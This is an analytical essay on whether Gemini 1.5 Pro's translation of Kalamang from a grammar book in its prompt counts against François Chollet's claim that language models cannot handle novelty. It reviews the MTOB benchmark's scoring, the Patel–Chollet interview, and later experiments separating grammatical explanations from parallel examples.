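# Does Gemini's in-context Kalamang translation refute Chollet's claim that language models cannot handle novelty?

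## The Kalamang test and what Gemini 1.5 scored

Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers. In February 2024 Google reported that its AI model Gemini 1.5 Pro, when given a Kalamang grammar book, could translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same book. The model had presumably met almost no Kalamang before. Four months later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the result to the AI researcher François Chollet as a counterexample to his claim that models of this kind cannot handle novelty. Chollet did not accept it. How strongly the result counts against his claim depends on what the test measured, and how well.

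Gemini 1.5 Pro is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict what comes next in very large amounts of text. This initial training, called pretraining, fixes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output for any input) before anyone uses it. In-context learning means doing a task using information in the prompt, with no change to the weights. If a model can translate a language that was missing from its pretraining text, it must be drawing on the prompt.

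A prompt has to fit into the model's context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Our next-generation model*, Google's announcement of Gemini 1.5, Pichai and Hassabis gave the window as 32,000 tokens for the previous Gemini and up to 1 million for 1.5 Pro. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, a critical University of Amsterdam re-examination of the test, that the whole Kalamang grammar book takes more than 200,000 tokens and that they knew of no family of models other than Gemini that could hold it.

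### Kalamang and its documentation

About 130 people speak Kalamang, in two villages on the largest of the Karas Islands, just off the coast of western New Guinea. *A grammar of Kalamang* (Visser, 2020), a doctoral thesis at Lund University, reports that all of them are over 30 and that children no longer learn the language from their parents. Visser expects it to die out within about 50 years. *How do we preserve indigenous languages* (Bloemink, 2025) reports that nobody had written Kalamang down before Visser arrived, and that she began by pointing at her hand and noting the word she heard.

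Visser collected more than 15 hours of recorded and transcribed speech during eleven months of fieldwork. The book edition of her grammar, *A grammar of Kalamang* (2022), contains more than 1,000 example sentences and comes with a dictionary. It is a reference grammar, which describes a language for linguists rather than teaching it to learners.

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer, Visser and three colleagues turned this documentation into Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB), a benchmark that tests translation between English and Kalamang from reference materials. *Cartridges* (2025), a later study that uses the benchmark, lists the materials as the grammar in plain text, a bilingual word list, and 375 parallel examples (sentences in both Kalamang and English). The grammar's explanations contain many more parallel examples.

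The choice of Kalamang was deliberate. *True Zero-shot MT*, an NLP News newsletter essay on the result, notes that Kalamang has no close relative with many speakers, so a model cannot draw on knowledge of one, and that it uses the Latin script, which models process easily. The Kalamang community also permitted the use of its data.

Google inferred that Kalamang was absent from Gemini 1.5's pretraining data because so few people speak it. According to the technical report, quoted in Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation*, the language has fewer than 200 speakers and therefore "virtually no presence on the web", so the model must rely on its prompt. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Visser's grammar has been free to download since January 2022, and Aycock and colleagues note that the test sentences have been online in her dictionary since November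 2020.

The model does badly without the book, which is better evidence that it learned little from any test sentences in its pretraining data. Jeff Dean, chief scientist of Google DeepMind, described Gemini 1.5 Pro's translations without the materials as almost random. Aycock and colleagues found the same with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model of the same generation. Without any materials, Flash translated a Kalamang sentence that means "He has a kidney-disease" as "You are very kind."

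Kalamang is not entirely new to LLMs, though, because its speakers borrow heavily from Malay and Indonesian, which LLMs handle well. In one test sentence, Flash translated *Camat* as "District Officer", its meaning in Indonesian, but the reference translation treats it as a person's name. The borrowing caused an error there, but it must help in other sentences.

### What a translator has to work out

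One sentence from Visser's grammar, which Aycock and colleagues reproduce, gives an idea of the task. Its English translation is "The dog ate the fish, after he ate." Linguists set such sentences out piece by piece, with an equals sign where a small grammatical element attaches to a word:

| Kalamang | bal | se | sor=at | na | ma | se | nan=i | koyet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | dog | already | fish + object marker | eat | he, she or it | already | eat + linker | finish |

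A word list supplies *bal*, *sor*, *na*, *ma* and *koyet*, but not *sorat*, which is how *sor=at* is written in ordinary text. The translator has to recognise *sor* with an ending attached and know what the ending does. Visser explains that *=at* marks the object of the verb and that speakers must use it on every object, except where another marker shows that the object is the topic. The translator also has to break down *nani*, whose second *n* belongs to a set of sounds that appear at the end of certain verbs for no reason Visser could find.

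The translator must also infer word order. Kalamang puts the subject first, the object second and the verb last, and *se* comes straight after the subject. Someone translating into English can get by without knowing this, because the dog is far more likely to have eaten the fish than the reverse. That doesn't help someone translating into Kalamang, who must move the verb to the end, attach *=at* to the fish, place *se* after the dog, and leave out "the", because Kalamang has no articles. The verb also has no past-tense form to match "ate".

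The end of the sentence is even harder to translate, because a dictionary entry for "finish" would not explain how the word is used here. Word for word, *ma se nani koyet* is "he already eat finish". Visser says the construction *=i koyet* marks an action as complete and leads into whatever comes next, as in "After cutting the stem, [I] cut its tips". Kalamang storytellers often repeat the end of one clause to begin another, so this may well be the start of a sentence whose rest is missing, which would account for the odd English.

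A learner could pick up these regularities from Visser's grammatical explanations or by inferring them from her parallel examples. MTOB scores only the finished translation, so it cannot distinguish the two routes. Researchers later ran experiments to try to separate them.

### The scores

Google reported its results in chrF, a measure that Maja Popović introduced in 2015. It compares a translation with a reference translation by counting the character sequences they share. Precision, *P*, is the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference. Recall, *R*, is the share of the reference's sequences that the translation recovers. *Linear-time Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding with Reference Aggregation* (2024) gives the formula that combines them:

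$$\text{chrF}_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

The parameter β sets the weight of recall relative to precision, and researchers usually report the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

A translator who forgets the object marker in *bal se sorat na*, the first half of the sentence above, would write *bal se sor na*. Without spaces, the faulty version has nine pairs of adjacent letters and the reference has eleven, with eight in common. Counting only these pairs, precision is 8/9 and recall is 8/11, so with β = 1 the score is 80. The real metric also counts longer sequences, which would lower the score, but the translator would still get credit for *sor*. A measure that compares whole words would count *sor* as wrong. That is why *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) prefers chrF for languages that express a lot of grammar through word endings.

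When Google launched Gemini 1.5 Pro, Dean gave its scores for translating English into Kalamang. With the grammar and the word list in its prompt, the model scored 58.3. The best earlier model had scored 45.8, and a person who learned from the same materials had scored 57.0. Pichai and Hassabis said the model translated into Kalamang at "a similar level" to a person who had studied the same material.

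The human translator was Tanzer, the benchmark's first author. According to NLP News, he read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated the test sentences over several weeks, using the parallel examples and the internet for reference. The human baseline is therefore one highly motivated learner who had somewhat more to consult than the model did.

### How far the measurement holds

Aycock and colleagues list several faults in the test, which do not all support the same conclusion. The most basic is that MTOB has only 50 test sentences in each direction, while standard translation tests have 500 or more. The sentences are also short and easy. To find out how easy, the researchers machine-translated the test set into Dutch, German, French and Spanish and ran Gemini 1.5 Flash on those versions. It scored far higher on them than it ever did on Kalamang, where its best scores stayed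 below 50 on chrF++, a stricter relative of chrF. So even on simple sentences, what the model gets from the prompt falls well short of its command of a language from pretraining.

The sample is also too small for Gemini's 1.3-point lead over Tanzer to be meaningful. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi et al., 2024) estimates that two systems must differ by at least 3.05 points of chrF before human judges will agree with the ranking nine times out of ten. The scores therefore support "similar level" but not "better than the human". Gemini's 12.5-point lead over the best earlier model easily clears that threshold.

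The second fault is that when Tanzer translated the test sentences himself, he did them one after another and could learn from the earlier ones. If this had any effect, it raised the score that Gemini had to match, so it hardly counts against Gemini's result.

Google also collected human ratings, which are open to a more serious objection. It asked the same person, who is not fluent in Kalamang, to judge the model's translations alongside his own. He may have recognised his own work, and he could not catch errors that only a speaker would notice. At the launch, a sceptic quoted by Slator asked whether any of the 200 people able to judge the translations had done so. The chrF scores avoid this problem because they are based on reference sentences from Visser's documentation. However, a correct translation loses points if it uses different words from the reference, and only a speaker could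 correct for this. Aycock and colleagues also wanted human judgements, but found it infeasible to engage proficient speakers.

chrF accounts for word order only indirectly, so their last complaint about the scoring, that it takes no account of word order, is slightly too strong. A character sequence can run across the boundary between two words, and a misplaced word breaks up such sequences. But if a translator puts the verb before the object, as English does, and writes *bal se na sorat*, nine of the eleven letter pairs survive, though fewer of the longer sequences do. This is a weakness when scoring a language whose word order differs from English. The Amsterdam group instead used chrF++, which, as *ParsTranslit* (2025) explains, also counts words and pairs of words and agrees more closely with human judges.

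The claim of parity with a human learner looks weak, because it rests on one learner, 50 easy sentences and a lenient metric, and Dean's figures cover only translation from English to Kalamang. The evidence that the materials helped is much stronger, because every condition used the same sentences and the same metric. The result also held with a different model and scoring method. Aycock and colleagues merged the two test sets into one of 100 sentences and scored Gemini 1.5 Flash with chrF++. Its score for translation into Kalamang rose from 11.0 with an empty prompt to 43.7 with the grammar, the word list and the extra parallel examples. A simple program that swapped each word for its nearest dictionary entry scored 18.9, so looking words up one at a time cannot account for most of the gain. With its weights unchanged, the model produced rough but recognisable Kalamang that it could not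 produce without the materials in its prompt.

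## What Patel argued and how Chollet replied

Patel had heard about the Kalamang result three months earlier from Sholto Douglas, who had worked on Gemini. In Patel's March podcast episode, *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken — How LLMs actually think* (2024), Douglas told him that the model had learned a language from its prompt "better than a human expert could". This overstated the result, since the human in the comparison was a learner rather than an expert and did about as well as the model.

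In June Patel interviewed Chollet, who was then a researcher at Google. The interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, came out the day Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a million-dollar prize for solving ARC, a set of grid puzzles Chollet had designed. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. LLMs did badly on ARC at the time, and Chollet took this as his main evidence that they cannot handle novelty.

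### Chollet's terms

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet distinguished skill, which is how well a system performs a given task, from intelligence, which he argued lies in the process of acquiring skills. In people the two go together, because a strong chess player must have learned the game. A chess program's skill may instead reflect the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet concluded that skill at a single task cannot demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

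Chollet told Patel that "reasoning" can mean two things. In template fetching, the reasoner recognises that a memorised procedure fits the problem, fills in the new values and runs it. In program synthesis, no memorised procedure fits, so the reasoner builds a new one from pieces of existing ones. In a post that month, Chollet used the equation *ax* + *b* = *c* as an example. Someone who memorised the method at school can solve 3*x* + 5 = 2 by filling in the numbers. Someone who knows only the four operations of arithmetic, and works out that they should subtract 5 and then divide by 3, has synthesised a program. Both get −1, so you can't tell from the answer which method they used.

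Chollet compared template fetching to a studious pupil who can't depart from what they have memorised, and program synthesis to a bright one who improvises. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that Chollet had given no evidence that the two differ in kind, and that the studious pupil might be GPT-4 and the bright one GPT-6. Chollet told Patel that people always mix the two methods and that there is a spectrum between them, which makes the sharp contrast in his post hard to defend.

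He also distinguishes degrees of generalization, the ability to handle situations unlike earlier ones. *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines local generalization as handling new cases of a known task, or of a well-defined set of known tasks, after training on a dense sample. For example, an image classifier may recognise cats in photographs it has never seen. Broad generalization covers a whole category of tasks, including situations the system's makers could not foresee, such as a robot making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet told Patel that LLMs can manage only local generalization.

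### A strong claim and a weak one

In the interview Chollet moved between two claims about LLMs. The stronger claim is that they cannot adapt to anything new. He told Patel that while answering a prompt "they cannot learn anything new", and that a model faced with something truly novel "will fail". He said that if LLMs could synthesise new programs, "however simple", they would be able to solve ARC. In his post that month, he wrote that LLMs cannot adapt to novelty beyond what they know, at least until someone adds a search process or further learning during use.

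The weak claim is that LLMs adapt poorly, and only near what they already know. "Clearly LLMs have some degree of generalization," Chollet told Patel. He explained that a model with a limited number of weights has no room to store every solution separately, so it has to store reusable pieces of programs. In the post he granted LLMs "some amount of adaptability", since they can interpolate between stored programs, but he did not think this gave them "any real ability to make sense of new situations".

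One clear success would refute the strong claim, but the weak claim is compatible with many successes on tasks close to the training data. Early in the interview, Chollet said he would change his mind about LLMs if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly novel relative to its training data. Patel offered one case, Kalamang, which could count towards that critical mass but not establish it alone, even if everyone agreed that the task was novel.

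Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, attacked the strong claim from another direction. He had solved half of a sample of ARC puzzles by having GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each one and keeping those that fitted the examples. He argued that three claims cannot all be true:

- Solving that many ARC puzzles takes at least a little learning during the test.
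- Choosing the best of a few thousand programs does not count as learning.
- LLMs never learn from their prompts.

Greenblatt rejected the last of these. A few thousand random programs would almost never include the right one, so GPT-4o must have used the examples in its prompt to get close. A defender of Chollet could instead argue that stored templates cover half of ARC, so that half requires no learning. Either way, Greenblatt's conclusion is compatible with the weak claim, because he thought GPT-4o learned much less competently than a person does.

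### Patel's argument

Patel brought up Kalamang to show that pretraining makes models better at learning. Step by step, his argument runs:

1. Kalamang was not in the model's pretraining data.
2. With a grammar book and a dictionary in its prompt, the model could translate into Kalamang.
3. So it learned a new task from its prompt.
4. It could do this because of what it had gained in pretraining.
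5. So pretraining increases a model's ability to learn new tasks.

Step 1 is probably close enough to the truth, given how badly the model did without the book. Step 2 also holds, though Patel overstated it. He said the model could basically "speak" the language, but MTOB tests only the written translation of short sentences. He also said "You just give it the dictionary", although a dictionary alone would not have been enough and he had mentioned the grammar book a moment before.

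Patel added that he could not learn to structure Spanish sentences from an English–Spanish dictionary. That is no doubt true, but Gemini also had a grammar. Tanzer, a person who worked from the same grammar, scored almost the same as Gemini. This partly supports Patel, because if Tanzer was learning, it is hard to deny that Gemini was too. But Tanzer may also have relied on a procedure he already knew, such as looking up each word, finding a similar example and copying its structure. Chollet accepts that people often work this way. He told Patel that someone adding numbers is running a memorised program, just as an LLM does.

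Chollet could accept modest versions of steps 4 and 5. He said that reasoning needs memory to supply its building blocks, and that bigger models need less data to pick up new patterns because they have more blocks to reuse. And no model could follow Visser's explanations without having learned English first. But Patel made a larger claim, that pretraining "bigger and bigger models" gives them a growing capacity to generalize. One model's score cannot establish that trend, and neither can Gemini's lead over the best earlier model, because Gemini also had a context window long enough for the whole book.

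That leaves step 3, and the question of whether the task was new.

### Chollet's two replies

Chollet did not discuss Kalamang at first. If Patel were right, he said, LLMs would do very well on ARC, because its puzzles are simple and require very little knowledge. He added that LLMs could apply a well-known cipher only with settings they had seen often.

This is an argument against Patel's conclusion, but it doesn't explain the translation result. It also assumes that an ability to learn new tasks would show up in every kind of task. A model might learn from grammar books and still fail at grid puzzles, and Chollet's own account allows for this. Later in the interview, he told Patel that bigger models keep getting better at picking up new patterns only to the extent that those patterns closely match what they have already learned. A grammar written in English matches an LLM's training much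 better than a grid of coloured squares does.

In *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, JWS (2024) sided with Chollet in the wider debate about memorisation but was unsure whose argument about Kalamang was stronger. JWS still found it "very odd" that leading models could translate the language but not solve ARC. JWS also thought Patel was judging what a system produces, while Chollet was judging how it produces it.

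Patel noticed his example had gone unanswered and asked again how Gemini had done it. Chollet said he would assume the model had "mined the required template" from its vast training data and was reusing it. He added that LLMs have "a very poor ability" to synthesise new templates or even adapt existing ones, and that they are "very much limited to fetching". The first remark fits the weak claim, and the second is close to the strong one. Patel then moved on to whether LLMs could replace programmers, and neither man returned to Kalamang.

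Chollet had to call the translation "fetching" because calling it recombination would concede Patel's point. He defines program synthesis as building something new from existing parts, and he says LLMs lack this ability. If Gemini combined things it knew, perhaps object markers from Turkish and verb-final word order from Japanese, with vocabulary from the word list, it was doing program synthesis by his definition. His argument therefore requires that the model found a procedure so nearly complete that it only had to fill in the Kalamang values.

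Chollet's claim is a little easier to defend if he allows for interpolation, because a model might blend its procedures for several similar languages without building a new one. He would then have to say where blending ends and recombination begins, and he seems to regard this as a matter of degree. He told Patel that an LLM another researcher had retrained briefly on each ARC puzzle performed "very shallow recombination", at the opposite end of the same spectrum from methods that search deeply for new programs. Gemini's weights did not change while it read the grammar, so Chollet could still deny that it did even this much. But if shallow recombination and deep search are on the same spectrum, the dispute is about how far along it Gemini got.

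### What was new about Kalamang

The sentences were new to the model, and so were almost all the words, apart from loans from Malay and Indonesian. The grammar was new as a combination, though many of its features occur in better-known languages. Translating with a glossary and examples was surely not new, because Gemini's training data almost certainly included other grammars, phrasebooks and language exercises, many with word-by-word translations like Visser's.

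Chollet's definitions don't settle whether Gemini's Kalamang translation shows local or broad generalization, because the answer depends on what counts as a task. If the task is to translate a language from a description of it, Kalamang is another instance of a known task, and success shows local generalization. If each language is a separate task, Gemini learned a new task from its prompt, which is closer to broad generalization.

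The template for *ax* + *b* = *c* has three slots for numbers. A template for Kalamang would need slots for rules, such as putting the verb last or attaching *=at* to objects. Such a template would act as an interpreter, which is a program that carries out instructions supplied in its input. An interpreter's procedure is fixed, but it can do anything that someone can write instructions for. If Gemini fetched a template of this kind, it could adapt to much that was not in its training data, and the strong claim would be effectively false.

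Chollet's best answer, which he did not give in the interview, is that Visser worked out the rules of Kalamang over months of fieldwork and the model received them in English, whereas ARC supplies only examples. On this view the intelligence behind the translations is largely Visser's, just as a chess program's skill reflects the intelligence of its programmers. In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) illustrate applying knowledge to something new with a similar case, in which a linguist examines an unfamiliar language and determines its parts of speech. Gemini did not have to determine them, because they were already in Visser's book. But this answer works only if the model relied on her explanations. If it inferred the rules from her parallel examples, it was doing something much more like solving an ARC puzzle.

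### Whether any result could count against the template reply

Chollet did not say what the template was or how anyone could tell if it were missing. Outsiders cannot search Gemini's training data for it. If a critic can assume a template after every success and the lack of one after every failure, no result can count against his claim. Patel made a similar complaint later in the interview, saying that when models do deal with novelty, "you just call it interpolation". Chollet answered that interpolation cannot handle every kind of novelty, or LLMs would already have general intelligence. That may be true, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether a given success was interpolation.

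The middle position of Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues has a similar problem. They think that LLMs extrapolate from their training data and that the prompt steers them to the relevant part of it. A model that sees "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" will answer 12, which is more than parroting, since the usual answer is 11. They count a success as applying knowledge only if neither memory nor extrapolation guided by the prompt can explain it. Memory is a fairly unlikely explanation for Gemini's Kalamang translation, but the test can't rule out extrapolation guided by the prompt, because it is designed to give the model a helpful prompt.

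Researchers can test the idea properly when they control the training data. In a common set-up, each task is a rule *y* = *βx* with its own value of *β*. The prompt contains a few pairs of *x* and *y*, and the model must predict *y* for a new *x*. A model that only fetches will weigh up the *T* rules from its training and average their predictions:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} p\left(\beta^{(t)} \mid \text{prompt}\right)\,\beta^{(t)}x$$

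Suppose training included only *y* = *x* and *y* = 3*x*. If the prompt follows *y* = 2*x*, the two known rules fit equally badly, but averaging them, which is interpolation, happens to give the right answer. If the prompt follows *y* = 5*x*, the fetching model fails because no average of 1 and 3 is 5. A model that works out *β* from the pairs succeeds in both cases.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) reports experiments in which models first approximate a general solution and memorise the training tasks only later in training. This happens even though the best strategy for the training objective is to match each prompt to the known rules, which would seem to rule out correct answers on unseen tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind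 LLMs, on similar tasks using linear functions. When the training tasks were too alike, the models could learn from a prompt only within the range they had trained on. With enough diversity, they switched to a solution that worked for every task of that type. So a transformer can either fetch a known rule or learn a new one from the prompt, depending on its training. These are toy problems, though, and they don't show which of the two Gemini did.

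One theoretical result favours Chollet. In *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) assumed that pretraining data is a mixture of many hidden tasks and proved that a model can then pick up those tasks efficiently from examples in its prompt. They found that this process is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". However, their proof covers only tasks in the mixture, and Patel and Chollet disagree about whether Gemini's pretraining data included the task of translating Kalamang.

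Chollet can fairly reply that his broader theory does make predictions. If LLMs mostly fetch, their performance should depend much more on a task's familiarity than on its difficulty. ARC offers one test of this, although he designed it before LLMs became prominent, to measure machine intelligence in a way that would resist memorisation. He has also responded to results that went against him. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on the puzzles in December 2024, he wrote that it showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison 2024). An equivalent test for translation would use a language no harder than Kalamang but with rules unlike those of any language in the training data. If a model translated it as well as Kalamang from a grammar book, templates for known languages could not explain the result. Chollet's assumption about Kalamang would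 be much more plausible if the model failed mainly where the rules were unfamiliar.

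## What the model learned from the book

Chollet could credit Visser with most of the reasoning only if Gemini relied on her grammatical explanations. If Gemini relied on her parallel examples, it either found the patterns in them itself or translated without using many.

To find out, Aycock and colleagues sorted the text of the grammar into two parts. One contained the parallel examples, including translated words and phrases, and came to about 18,000 words. The other contained the explanations, about 81,000 words. They gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model in Google's announcement, cost too much to use, so it remains possible that Pro got more out of the explanations. Flash's chrF++ scores on the 100 test sentences were:

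| Material in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

The model translated into English as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. It scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book when translating into Kalamang, but the gap shrank to 0.7 when the researchers set out the examples more clearly, with the meaning of each piece of the sentence between the sentence and its translation. The model did worse with the explanations alone than with a plain word list, although the explanations are far longer.

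Testing the explanations without the examples may slightly understate their value. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2025) suggests that a grammar with its examples cut out could confuse a model. But even the whole book, which has no such gaps, added little beyond what the examples provided alone.

Shaw, Mee and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with Kanuri in *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025). Kanuri has millions of speakers in and around Nigeria but little presence online. Parallel sentences helped most, according to both automatic scores and human judges. The grammar alone was better than nothing but did not work well. The judges also found that the model conveyed meaning more reliably than it produced grammatical Kanuri, as one would expect if it had learned more vocabulary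 than grammar.

### How much of it was vocabulary

Aycock and colleagues then asked whether the explanations contributed anything beyond the words they happen to mention. For each prompt they worked out its coverage, the share of the distinct words in the test set that also appear in the prompt. They fitted a straight line for each direction of translation:

$$\text{chrF++} \approx a + b \times \text{coverage}$$

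Prompts with more of the right words got higher scores, whether those words came from examples, explanations or a list. This relationship was statistically significant in both translation directions, and every prompt fell within the 95% confidence band around the fitted line.

The line doesn't prove that Flash learned only vocabulary. chrF++ measures matching characters and words, so it will rise when a model knows more words. Coverage can also include some grammar. An example sentence may contain *sorat*, the word for "fish" with its object marker attached, whereas a word list gives only *sor*. A model that copies *sorat* from an example gets the marker right even if it doesn't know what the marker does.

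Missing vocabulary does seem to be a large part of the problem, though. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) trained models on artificial data made from grammar books. Its best Kalamang model's errors were mostly repeated words or invented content when the input contained unfamiliar words. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) found that dictionary entries in the prompt helped most when a model had the least other information to use. For a small Qwen model translating from invented languages, the entries added 9.8 chrF++ points for languages with vocabulary made up from scratch and 5.1 points for languages that borrow from natural ones.

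The Amsterdam group also fine-tuned a small translation model, changing its weights by training it further on the book's parallel examples. After about an hour on one graphics processor, it scored 34.2 into Kalamang, almost the same as Flash with the whole book, and 28.6 into English, where Flash was clearly better. The small model wasn't trained on the book's explanations, so a system can roughly match Flash's score into Kalamang without them, though this doesn't show that Flash learned the same way.

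### What this does to each side's argument

Patel presented Gemini as having learned a language from a grammar book. If Pro worked the way Flash did, it mostly wasn't reading Visser's rules and applying them, so the result is weak evidence that LLMs can learn grammar from a description.

The results do not undermine his claim that the model learned something from its prompt, and a comparison with the small translation model makes that claim hard to dispute. The small model clearly learned some Kalamang when training changed its weights, and Flash reached about the same level from a prompt, with its weights unchanged.

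Because Visser's explanations contributed so little to the results, Chollet can no longer give them most of the credit. But he can still reply that the model used a template, since a template allows for new vocabulary. A model with a stored procedure for translating from a glossary could fill in Kalamang words much as a pupil fills in the numbers in *ax* + *b* = *c*.

Flash did more than this only if it picked up some grammar. Aycock and colleagues tested that by asking it to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and the same sentence with its words rearranged. When they shuffled all the words, Flash was up to 18 percentage points more accurate with the examples than with the explanations. When they swapped only two neighbouring words, it did poorly with every prompt, scoring around 7 points above its accuracy with no materials. Flash had apparently inferred the rough word order of Kalamang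 sentences from the examples but not the details, which is still more than filling in vocabulary.

Accuracy was highest when the researchers combined the examples with a standardised list of the language's grammatical features, such as its word order. So for this task, Flash could use a grammatical description that set out each feature explicitly. The list was nearly as long as Visser's explanations, so length alone is unlikely to explain why it helped more. Her prose may have been too technical for the model to extract the relevant information.

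### Languages hidden behind a cipher

Marmonier and colleagues come closer to isolating the explanations. They enciphered French and Latin by replacing each letter with another letter or a pair of letters, so that the grammar stayed regular but the words became unrecognisable. In half of the French-based items they also reversed the order of the letters, which turned endings into prefixes and put the words in reverse order. Each of the 1,400 test items had its own cipher and so was in a different language.

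In one of these languages, *tuyau*, the French for "pipe", becomes *jumiwom*. An excerpt from the accompanying grammar gives the rule that nouns ending in *-wom* form their plural with *-qo* instead of *-we*, so "pipes" is *jumiwomqo*. The model then has to apply the rule to other nouns.

Every prompt supplied the dictionary entries the model needed, so vocabulary coverage could not account for differences between prompts. Some prompts added the grammar's examples, and others added the excerpts with both explanations and examples. The researchers accepted only exact translations, apart from half marks for a misplaced adjective and some freedom of word order in the Latin-based languages. That is much stricter than chrF. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, got these results when translating from English:

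| Items and model | Dictionary only | With examples | With grammar excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plurals, original model | 0% | 15% | 66% |
| All 14 kinds of item, original model | 0% | 1.8% | 9.5% |
| All 14 kinds of item, fine-tuned model | 0% | 1.4% | 62.9% |
| Four Latin-based kinds, fine-tuned model | 0% | 0.5% | 0.75% |

The 66% score on plurals is good evidence for Patel's view. The original model was following a written rule about strings of letters that it could not have seen before, and it scored only 15% with the examples alone. This is hard to reconcile with the strong version of Chollet's claim, that LLMs cannot learn anything new from a prompt. Chollet could say that the model already had a template for swapping one word ending for another, but that template would have to take a new rule as its input.

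The sharp drop on harder items favours Chollet. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell to 31% when it also had to place and inflect a masculine adjective, and to 3% when the adjective was feminine, because it then had to form the feminine before the plural. It scored zero on sentences such as "the crosses that we chose", where French makes the participle agree with the noun. The model could apply one rule fairly well but could seldom combine several, and Chollet's program synthesis consists of combining rules.

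Fine-tuning on worked solutions to French-based items raised the average greatly. The ciphers in the test were new, so the model had learned a procedure that worked for any language with disguised French grammar, rather than memorising words or endings. The procedure did not help with Latin-based languages. The fine-tuned model was no better than the original at translating into them, and its average for translating out of them fell from about 10% to 1%.

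Marmonier and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained one version of the model on seven courses of increasing difficulty and tested it after each. After five courses it still got every item with participle agreement wrong. The sixth course introduced the construction, and accuracy on the simplest such items rose to 48%. The model had not learned to use grammar books in general, or it would have made some progress on these items before the sixth course. This fits Chollet's view that a language model has a stock of templates, each covering problems close to those in its training.

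Latin grammar was not new to GPT-4o-mini, whose training data surely included a good deal of Latin and many descriptions of it. If the model had a template for Latin, the cipher prevented it from recognising when to use that template.

### Finding a rule and applying it

Explanations helped in this experiment but barely helped with Kalamang, probably in part because Marmonier and colleagues supplied only the relevant excerpts, while a model translating Kalamang had to find the relevant rules in a whole book. *Reasoning over Grammar* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models had trouble retrieving the right rule and applying complex ones.

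Pei and colleagues tried to remove both difficulties. They had the model translate into English from Xibe, spoken in northwest China, and Chintang, spoken in Nepal. One prompt contained dictionary entries and a list of the rules relevant to the sentence. The other arranged the same information as a step-by-step analysis, with blanks for the model to fill in as it combined words into phrases. For Chintang, the analysis raised chrF by up to 11.9 points.

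So models can use grammar when someone has worked out where each rule applies. But the researchers generated these analyses from sentences whose grammatical structure was already annotated. When they trained models to write the analyses themselves, the models learned the format but often got the content wrong. Chollet could fairly say that much of the reasoning happened before the model saw the prompt.

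### Practice at learning languages

Practice on other languages might help an LLM that is poor at using a grammar and a dictionary. Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, tested this on small models, including a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights. They trained the models on four varieties of Romansh, which is spoken in Switzerland, and on seven languages with published grammars, but not on Kalamang.

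Each prompt contained dictionary entries, a few parallel examples and usually two passages from a grammar. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Here the reward *r* for each translation was its chrF score, and the training compared it with the other attempts at the same sentence:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The group's rewards have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. A translation with a positive *A* scored above the mean, so training adjusted the weights to favour it.

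After this practice, the Qwen model's score for translating into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6 on the 100-point scale. The model also improved by about 7 to 10 points on Dinka, Wolof, Guarani and Kachin, none of which it had practised, though some may have been in its pretraining data. Its Kalamang score was still far below the 58.3 that Dean reported for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Roughly seven of the nine points gained seem to come from practice in using the language materials. The model could also have gained points by learning to write answers that chrF favours, because chrF was both the reward and the test. The researchers separated the two effects by training another copy with the same reward but no language materials, then giving it the materials at test time. That copy scored about 28, roughly seven points below the model trained with the materials.

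Šnajdr and colleagues also trained Qwen to reproduce correct translations, using the same prompts. This version did better than the reinforcement-learning version on Romansh, but on the four additional unseen languages it scored between 1 and 6 points, well below the untrained model. It had learned the practised languages but become worse at using the prompt, while reinforcement learning had made the model better at using the prompt.

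On Patel's reading, the model had learned how to learn. It applied its new skill to unrelated languages without further training. Without the materials in its prompt, it scored only 16.9 on Kalamang, so it was clearly drawing on them.

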